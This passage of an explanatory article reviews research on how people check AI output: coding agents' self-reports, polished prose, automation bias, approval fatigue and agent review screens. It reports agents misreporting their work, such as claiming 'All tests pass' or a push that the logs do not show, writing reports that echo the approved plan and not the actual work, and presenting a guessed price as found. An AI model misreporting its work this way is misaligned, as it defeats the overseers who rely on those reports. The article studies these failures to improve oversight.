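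Readers also can't tell that the work went badly from the fact that a report leaves a lot out. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjustment for the length of the session and the report. The paper's abstract describes omission as independent of later correction. Although the difference is statistically significant, the abstract is close enough in practice because nobody could spot a difference that small.

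### Reports that drift back to the plan

The obvious way for readers to check an agent's self-report is to compare it with the plan they approved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that this comparison may mislead readers exactly when the agent has departed from the plan.

They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the same six kinds of action. Let LCS(*A*, *B*) be the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both *A* and *B* in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

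divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan,

drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report.

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order. Drift, which the researchers call "repair", is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

For example, an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but it reads the file, edits it twice and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the agent then reports that it completed all three steps, the report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so drift is (3 − 2)/3, or 1/3.

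Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift towards the plan was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the actual work. But drift was higher in sessions that strayed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55), and in those that strayed furthest, the reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work.

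Part of this trend follows from the formulas. When an agent follows its plan exactly, the log contains the whole plan, so a report can't share more steps with the plan than with the log, and drift must be zero or negative whatever the agent writes. The formulas don't force drift to become positive when the agent strays, so the evidence for the trend comes from the sessions with high divergence. That evidence is fairly coarse because the six categories don't separate running the tests from running some other command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also point out that a report can imply the wrong sequence of steps and still be right about the outcome.

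Even with these reservations, the finding is a problem for anyone who approves a plan and then reads a report that matches it. Readers may take the match as confirmation even though the same agent wrote both texts.

### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported. They settled 45% of the claims with simple rules, such as checking whether a named file appeared in the log. A language model judged most of the rest by reading possibly relevant actions from the log. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

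The model labeled 67% of the claims as supported, compared with only 36% in the human coding. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.185. In most of the disagreements, the model labeled a claim as supported when the human coding did not (37 claims, compared with only seven the other way around).

If the human coding is correct, the model caught only 41% of the unsupported claims (26 of 63), even though it had the log to work from, and wrongly flagged 19% of the supported ones (7 of 36).

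Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The human figure can't replace it, because the 99 claims came only from those the rules couldn't settle and weren't a simple random sample even of those. It is still unknown how often self-reports contain false claims. The omission score is more reliable, since a model that matches claims to actions too readily can only make the reports look more complete than they are.

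### What the summary alone can reveal

A reader can catch some errors without opening another document, such as unfilled blanks or sentences that contradict each other. They can also see when a summary leaves out something they explicitly asked for, like the mayor's action items.

Readers can also catch errors that clash with what they already know. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) describes an AI summary that listed a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as "severe" instead of "moderate". A doctor who had treated the patient for years would probably spot the error, but a doctor meeting the patient for the first time, who needs the summary most, would not.

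Other errors look entirely reasonable until someone opens the record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), an AI summary explained that a patient's diabetes medication had gone up because their condition was getting worse. A clinician who read the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the blood test for checking their condition hadn't been done yet. (Summaries by human clinicians did no better on this count: raters found 12 inaccuracies in theirs and 11 in the AI's.)

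Doctors can miss an error in an AI's notes even if they remember the conversation perfectly. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into simulated consultations in Spanish and English to see which ones ended up in the AI's notes. If a mistranslation did, a doctor who speaks no Spanish would find that the note matched what they had heard.

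Agents' claims about outcomes are often the hardest to check. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich judged by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained no command that ran a test, only searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no push.

Agents write "All tests pass" both when it is true and when it is false. If nothing else in the agent's report distinguishes the two cases, a more suspicious developer will catch more of the false claims but also reject more of the true ones. To tell them apart, the developer has to open the log and look for the command that ran the tests.

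## Why do reviewers accept polished text?

A developer who reads "All tests pass" could open the log, and a doctor could compare a drafted reply with the patient's record, but often they don't. The table lists four common explanations and what researchers would expect to find if each were true.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Easy reading feels like truth | People believe the same claim more when it is easier to read, even when someone pays them to be right |
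| Polish signals effort and a finished state | Telling people that the work is unfinished raises the catch rate, although the text stays the same |
| Checking costs more than it seems worth | Easier checks or bigger rewards raise the catch rate |
| Approval becomes a habit | The catch rate falls as approvals pile up, and recovers when the prompt looks different but the risk is the same |

Several of these reasons may apply to the same reviewer at once. Only two of them, easy reading and signs of effort, depend on polish. A reviewer who finds checking too much work, or who clicks "Approve" out of habit, would accept a clumsy text just as readily. The evidence that polish hides errors consists mostly of psychology experiments on single sentences and one company's test of a single document. The evidence on habit and the effort of checking is closer to real review work, but much of it is self-reported.

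### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is how easily someone takes in a piece of information. The theory is that people notice this ease and, when they have little else to go on, treat it as a sign that the information is true.

In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, including false ones, but stayed about the same for new statements.

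Repetition makes a sentence easier to take in, but it could also persuade people that they had heard the fact from a second source. To rule this out, Reber and Schwarz changed only the colour of the print in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). People read statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were either easy or hard to read. They judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy ones more often. The ease of reading probably made the difference.

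Few of those readers can have known where Osorno is, whereas a reviewer often knows something about the subject. But knowledge doesn't seem to protect people fully. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer. Paying people for correct judgments doesn't seem to help much either, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (2022).

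People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach gave people practice in which statements that were easy to process tended to be false, and afterwards they were more likely to judge such statements false. Readers may have learned to trust fluent prose in a similar way, because before language models, a well-written account of a medical record usually came from someone who had read the record. A model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers ought to unlearn this trust, but they can only do so from errors they find out about.

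This claim is often confused with another, that hard-to-read text makes people reason better. That second claim comes from *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), in which Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three trick problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who read the problems in a small, pale italic font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a clear font. If this effect were reliable, a designer could improve a review screen by making it harder to read.

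Later studies did not replicate the finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on how many problems people solved. They also found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, or in different settings and formats. The hard fonts only made people slightly slower. For *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated another experiment from the original paper, which used logic problems, in dozens of samples and also found that hard-to-read print didn't help.

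Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. When the question was in a clear font, 88% failed to notice that it should have said Noah, compared with 53% when the font was hard to read. This was a small study of the same type as the one that failed to replicate, so it isn't a sound basis for designing a review screen until a larger study finds the same thing.

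The failed replications don't affect the finding that claims are more believable when they are easier to process, but they do mean that designers can't expect to counter the effect by making text unpleasant to read. All of these experiments used single sentences or short puzzles, where ease came from the font or from repetition. Polishing a whole document also changes its wording and layout, and doesn't always make it easier to read.

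### Signs of effort and a finished state

Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (2026) describes an experiment that varied polish directly. The company, which makes software for teams, recruited 950 office workers and analysed 903 responses after discarding suspicious ones. Each participant reviewed a colleague's draft proposal for reducing support requests to an IT department.

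The researchers planted two flaws in a proposal to build a self-help hub. One was a missing step, because nothing in the proposal would bring employees to the hub. The other was a wrong step, because success was to be measured by website visits instead of by a fall in support requests.

One group read a rough version of the proposal. Another read a version that an AI tool had polished. Atlassian defines polishing as fixing the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. A third group read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

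| Measure | Polished version without a label, compared with the rough one |
|---|---|
| Flagging the missing adoption plan | 22% less likely |
| Flagging the wrong measure of success | 15% less likely |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% more |
| Reading speed | 31% slower |
| Rating the author's effort as high | 1.7 times as likely |
| Rating the draft as highly finalised | 2.5 times as likely |

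Atlassian doesn't say whether the percentages are relative, and it gives no catch rate for any version. If half the readers of the rough draft had flagged the missing adoption plan, a relative drop of 22% would bring that to 39%, while a drop of 22 percentage points would bring it to 28%.

The most surprising result is that people took much longer to read the polished version, which suggests that skimming doesn't explain why they missed its flaws. The slower reading also fits badly with the idea that people believed the text because it was easy to read. Business language may be harder to read than plain words, and decoding it may even have left readers with less attention for the content.

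Greater length probably explains some of the extra time. If both figures describe reading, the polished version must have been longer, by 12% if "slower" refers to words per minute and by 24% if it refers to time per word. The experiment would then have tested polish and length together.

The label almost entirely removed the effect of polish, according to Atlassian. It didn't change a word of the proposal, so reviewers must have been reacting to what they thought the document was. The share who rated the draft as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21% with the label. (The figure for the rough version works out at about 15%.) But 69% thought the author had put in a lot of effort, compared with 64% without the label. Reviewers therefore seem to have held back more because the work looked finished than out of respect for the author's effort.

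This result is hard to attribute to the label alone, because the same group also got an explicit request for feedback, and people who are asked for criticism tend to give more of it, whatever the document looks like. A group that received the rough draft with the same request, or the polished draft with only the label, would have helped separate the two effects.

It is also unclear whether reviewers overlooked the flaws or noticed them and kept quiet. Readers of the polished version were less willing to give any feedback, but their willingness returned to normal with the label. Both changes could come from a shift in how readily people approve (their criterion). The experiment can't show whether polish made reviewers worse at telling good proposals from bad ones, because every version contained the same two flaws and there was no sound proposal to reject by mistake.

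People under 30 and entry-level staff flagged far fewer flaws when the proposal was polished, while polish made little difference to managers or to people aged 46 and over. Experience may explain the difference, since someone who has seen several internal websites fail for lack of visitors will look for an adoption plan however polished the document is. That would fit the evidence that readers notice omissions when they expect the missing item. Senior staff may also feel freer to criticise a finished-looking document. Atlassian publishes no figures for these groups.

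One company ran this study itself, using a single document, and a language model decided which written answers had identified a flaw. The proposal came from a colleague, which gave readers two reasons to be lenient: polish used to be decent evidence of a colleague's effort, and it is tactful to go easy on someone who seems to have finished. Neither reason applies to an AI agent, which formats text without effort and has no feelings to hurt. Readers may react to an agent's plan in the same way out of habit, but nobody has shown this with the same study design.

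### When checking seems too expensive

A reviewer may suspect that a text is wrong and still decide that checking isn't worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the text is faulty, *c* the chance that a check would reveal the fault, *L* the loss the check would prevent and *k* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a developer thinks that one report in 50 contains a false claim, that reading the log would reveal it nine times in ten, and that missing it would mean an hour of repairs. Reading the log would therefore save an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 60 minutes, or just over one minute per report. If reading it takes five minutes, it makes sense to skip it.

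The calculation goes wrong when its inputs are wrong. Developers estimate *p* from the errors they have noticed, so those who rarely check will tend to guess too low. Polished text might lower that estimate too. The loss may also fall on somebody else, such as a patient or a customer.

Developers' own accounts fit this explanation well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write, according to 69% of them, and 51% said problems are hard to spot in plausible-looking code. Agents often told 41% of them that work was finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got plausible but incorrect output. Many of these people distrust what agents write and still can't read all of it. By contrast, 90% of the doctors in the portal experiment called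 the drafts trustworthy. Asking reviewers how confident they are would be an easy way to distinguish those who trust the text from those who distrust it but can't check it all.

Experiments on automation bias show that people follow an AI system's advice even when it is unpolished. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. It suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

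| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggested BI-RADS category was wrong. Polish can't be the reason for these errors, because a BI-RADS category has no grammar, formatting or professional wording.

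The table probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the radiologists had suggestions for every image and might have done worse without any than they did with correct advice (middle column). Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in real systems and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that experience reduces the effect of wrong advice without eliminating it, but not how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in a clinic.

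In a smaller study of brain scans, an AI system's false marks misled less experienced readers but not the most experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without the system's marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when the marks were hidden, but in only seven when they were shown. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

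The experts may have done better on the brain scans because the AI's marks were easier to check. An expert can dismiss a mark after looking at one spot, but a radiologist checking a category for a whole mammogram has to read the mammogram again. Sánchez suggests something similar about AI advice in general, that a flag on an image is quick to inspect, while checking a diagnosis written in fluent language takes about as much reasoning as making one. No study in the review tested this explanation directly, and the two imaging experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether it is right.

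People also rely on an AI system when it raises no alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. People reading a summary may likewise assume that it includes everything important, which is another reason to expect them to miss omissions.

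These problems also occur with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

People don't always follow fluent advice, either. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If people always accepted well-written text, the physicians using GPT-4 should have scored much closer to the model. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression, though the trial didn't measure either.

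### Habit and approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts may gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue. It differs from deciding that a check isn't worth the effort, because the person clicks automatically on seeing the prompt, without weighing anything up.

The clearest sign that reviewers catch less as a session goes on comes from Anthropic's test with paid testers. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check on the same commands performed the same regardless of session length.

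Habit could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but there are other possible explanations. A tester who was weighing the odds would also relax, because fifty harmless prompts in a row are fair evidence that the next will be harmless. Testers who read nothing also get through prompts faster, so they may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt and so be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Even at the start, before a habit from that session had much time to form, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. They may have brought the habit with them, or they may not have recognised the danger.

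Changing a prompt's appearance would help separate habit from a judgment about risk, because a new colour or layout doesn't make the command more dangerous. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tried this with computer security warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Brain scans showed that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. This is good evidence that people habituate to warnings, but the study measured brain activity and mouse movements, not whether people caught bad commands.

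Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers' care in reviewing an agent's code doesn't carry over to its other actions. A developer may study the code but approve the command that runs it without close review. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. This included 61% of the 105 who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

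Still, the developers were more careful with some requests than others. Only 21% often skipped close review when approving requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were also less likely to approve destructive commands without reading them. Habit alone wouldn't produce these differences, so the developers must still have been using some judgment about risk.

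Developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among them, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about problems probably doesn't make people careless, and people who give agents more freedom may simply run into more problems. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that warning developers will make them review more closely.

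All of these figures are self-reports from people recruited through social media and a paid survey site. People who approve prompts without noticing them may not remember doing so.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and what the action could do. For the most part, people seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the risk of not checking. The researchers also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. A product that stops asking for permission after ten approvals may be relying on ones the user gave because they were tired.

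### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in an earlier post about the design of its automated check that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. The company wrote that a rate this high suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively", which may be true, but the acceptance rate can't establish it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects all 100, along with 200 safe ones, perhaps because they were unnecessary. A careless reviewer who rejects 3% of prompts at random also rejects about 300, but catches only about three of the dangerous ones.

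| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 97% | 100% |
| Random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% | 3% |

Both approve 97% of prompts. A high approval rate is evidence of missed errors only if we know how many items were faulty. If 1,000 of the 10,000 commands had been dangerous, a person who rejected 300 could have caught at most 30% of them. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of dangerous commands in real sessions.

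The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they wanted. The rules for which commands need approval may also have changed.

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of the active users of its command-line tool have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Nearly all of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Some of these users are surely being reckless, but others may have decided to watch the agent's work instead of approving each step.

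Usage data gives some support to the view that people who approve more of an AI's work aren't necessarily less attentive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a separate Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so counting approvals alone would make them look less attentive than they are. The interruptions don't prove that experienced users catch more errors, because they may give the agent harder work, with more to interrupt.

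A reviewer can also read an approval prompt carefully and still approve something harmful because the prompt doesn't show what will happen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and security weaknesses. They judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the 80, the prompt was uninformative.

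Like the Reddit complaints, these reports don't show how common each cause is, but they do show why attention isn't always enough. One permission prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs a script. The danger was in the script, which the prompt didn't display, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

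## Does a clearer screen make errors easier to find?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether showing more information in a clearer layout helps people catch errors. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, the web agent that booked the shuttle, with 12 people in each. Their best screen did not increase the number of wrong answers people caught, and people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it than with the ordinary screen. The studies were very small, and all the participants worked for a large technology firm and had used agents before.

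### A guessed ticket price

In the first study, people gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work however they liked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year.

Ten of the 12 completed runs produced a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. It did this in six runs. Only three users noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure.

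The guess is hard to spot in the result because a saving calculated from a guessed price looks the same as one calculated from a real price. For the aquarium, the agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching then. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website makes residents tick a box, so the agent seems to have done whatever was easiest on each site.

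Magentic-UI describes each action in text and stores screenshots beside the descriptions, but nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans wordy or repetitive. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured how much of such a record a reader needs. They examined 96 records of web agents, averaging 12.3 steps each, and judged that on average only 3.1 steps helped to show how the agent reached its answer. The others included page loads, scrolling and failed attempts. A summary that left those out would save readers a lot of work, as long as it kept the steps that helped.

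### Three shorter versions of the record

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short text with citations, in which readers could click underlined phrases to see the matching screenshots. The last was a list of the requirements the answer had to meet, each with a box that was ticked if the agent had met it, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington.

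With each design, people judged three finished answers, two of which were wrong. They could say an answer was correct, incorrect, or that they didn't have enough information to decide. The full trace was always available on the same screen. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
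|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The list did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgments on wrong answers, and each design was tested with different tasks. One wrong answer shown with the list was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offers classes before 7 am. Many readers would doubt that answer in any design. Neither of the wrong answers shown with the flowchart was a claim that something didn't exist.

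The scoring also differed between designs. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct judgment for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. This may have made citations look more effective than they were.

The list may have helped partly because it was awkward to use. People spent about a third longer on each answer than with the other designs, and consulted the original trace eight times, versus four with the flowchart and two with the citations. One participant complained that the list left the context "very torn apart". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether this distance from the agent's process makes people think harder.

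On average, participants ranked the original trace last of the four displays for overall preference. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the trace first, because of its detail.

### When a sensible method gives a wrong answer

Six of the 12 people in the design study defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

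The aquarium task shows why this doesn't follow. A sensible method is to look up the ticket and pass prices, multiply, and subtract. The agent can follow that method and still guess the youth price while looking up the tickets. In a flowchart, the box for that step could look the same whether the agent found the price or made it up.

A sound method is also weaker evidence of a right answer when the task is longer. If all *n* steps have to go right, and each does so independently with probability *q*, a sound method gives the right answer with probability *q*ⁿ. With ten steps and a 95% success rate for each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

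Seeing the process does help people notice a faulty method. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant spotted that the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children. A reader can also find this kind of missing step in a plan. The flowchart is much less useful for finding errors in how the agent carried out a step, because it leaves out the details that would reveal them.

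Lim, Shin and Hong ran a larger experiment for *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), in which 50 people reviewed a language model's answers to arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. Some solutions contained a single planted error. People again preferred structured formats, which started with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms and sometimes showed high trust and little willingness to check.

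The comparison isn't perfectly even because, for the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the formats, including one that splits the problem into parts. If factual errors are harder to find, those two formats will look worse overall than they should, so the researchers also report the results separately for each type of question.

### The controlled test

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots, with the evidence highlighted. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

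Twelve new participants used both this screen and the ordinary trace, judging two right and two wrong answers on each. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely. The researchers balanced the tasks between the two screens, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the three summaries.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
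| Wrong answers caught (reconstructed) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| False alarms (reconstructed) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The paper doesn't give catch rates, so the two rows marked "reconstructed" are calculated from its other figures. Twelve people each judged four answers per screen, for a total of 48 judgments for each screen, 24 of them about wrong answers. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 correct judgments) with the ordinary trace and 77.1% (37 correct) with the new screen.

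The next step is to find the false alarms. The published results include people who rejected a right answer only for the ordinary trace. Their confidence ratings have a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two ratings, a 1 and a 2. With two false alarms, people must have accepted 22 of the 24 right answers. The number of wrong answers caught is then

35 − 22 = 13 with the ordinary trace, and

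37 − 24 = 13 with the new screen.

The confidence ratings offer a check on these counts. If they are right, weighting the average for each kind of judgment by its count should give the published overall average. For the ordinary trace,

(13 × 3.54 + 11 × 3.64 + 2 × 1.50 + 22 × 5.05) ÷ 48 = 4.17,

which matches the paper. The same calculation gives 4.60 for the new screen, which also matches, and the average times fit too.

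The catch rate was therefore 54% on both screens, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. But the sample is too small to show that the screens are equally good. With 13 catches out of 24 on each screen, a standard 95% confidence interval for each catch rate runs from about a third to three-quarters. A true difference of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction could fairly easily have produced these results.

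The other differences are also uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measure them with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For the time people took to catch an error, *g* is −0.65 (interval −1.54 to 0.12). The interval includes zero, so the new screen may not have saved any time, although the abstract says it did. For confidence in wrong answers that people accepted, *g* is 0.85 (interval 0.01 to 1.88), and the interval only just excludes zero. Both intervals treat judgments by the same person as if they came from different people, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

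Still, the confidence ratings are worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so they seem to have had some sense that the answer might be wrong. With the new screen, they were about equally confident in both cases. If larger studies find the same thing, a product with a clear screen couldn't use people's doubts to decide which approvals to check again.

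*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of 36 people overseeing agents. Their confidence was about the same on every task, while the share of defects they found varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the hidden defect. In the controlled test of Magentic-UI, people also often checked the arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, a person could check the subtraction without asking where the youth price came from.

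### What a green check mark means

The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the screen showed a green check mark.

A mark like this can reveal only the problems that the agent recorded. If the agent noted in the trace that the youth price was missing, the reader would see a question mark or an assumption. If it recorded a wrong price as one it had found, the reader would see the same green check mark as for a right price, and might mistake it for an independent check. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, although they came from the same agent.

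Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green marks raised confidence, but they can't confirm this from their experiment because the new screen also added highlights, links and a short summary. Testing a version without the marks would help settle the question.

The marks might also mislead people less if an independent program assigned them after checking the agent's sources. The researchers suggest using automated judges for this. But a judge that reads only the agent's trace could repeat the agent's mistakes, and even a judge that reads the sources will make some mistakes.

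### When explanations make checking cheaper

Some explanations help people catch errors. The best evidence comes from a maze experiment in which people could check the AI's answer by following a line.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was wrong a fifth of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

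Drawing the route on the maze made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, probably because following the words was nearly as tiring as solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they were paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer.

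These results fit the cost-benefit account of checking, and they show how an explanation can lower the cost, *k*. Let *R* be the effort of redoing the task and *V* the effort of checking the explanation. Someone who wants to be sure will choose the cheaper option, so

*k* = min(*R*, *V*).

An explanation lowers *k* only if *V* is smaller than *R*. In a small maze, both are small and nearly equal, but in a large maze *V* is much smaller than *R* because tracing a line takes far less effort than finding the way out.

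But an easy check helps only if it reveals the error. In the maze experiment, every wrong route had a visible flaw. In one version, Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The colouring practically showed people the answer, as did the hand-written explanations in the robot puzzle.

Magentic-UI's summaries had neither advantage. They could hide the error, and checking them doesn't seem to have been much faster than doing the tasks from scratch. Participants in the design study estimated that doing the tasks themselves would take 7.1 to 7.7 minutes on average, depending on the design they were about to use. Reviewing the finished answers took 6.5 to 8.7 minutes. The comparison is rough because the longest estimate they could choose was "10+" minutes and they were thinking aloud as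 they reviewed.

In the controlled test, many participants redid the task in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two screens, since a person who redoes the task hardly needs the summary. It may also have made the 54% catch rate higher than it would be in everyday use. Several participants said they would want a lighter way of checking because they wouldn't put in that much effort in daily life.

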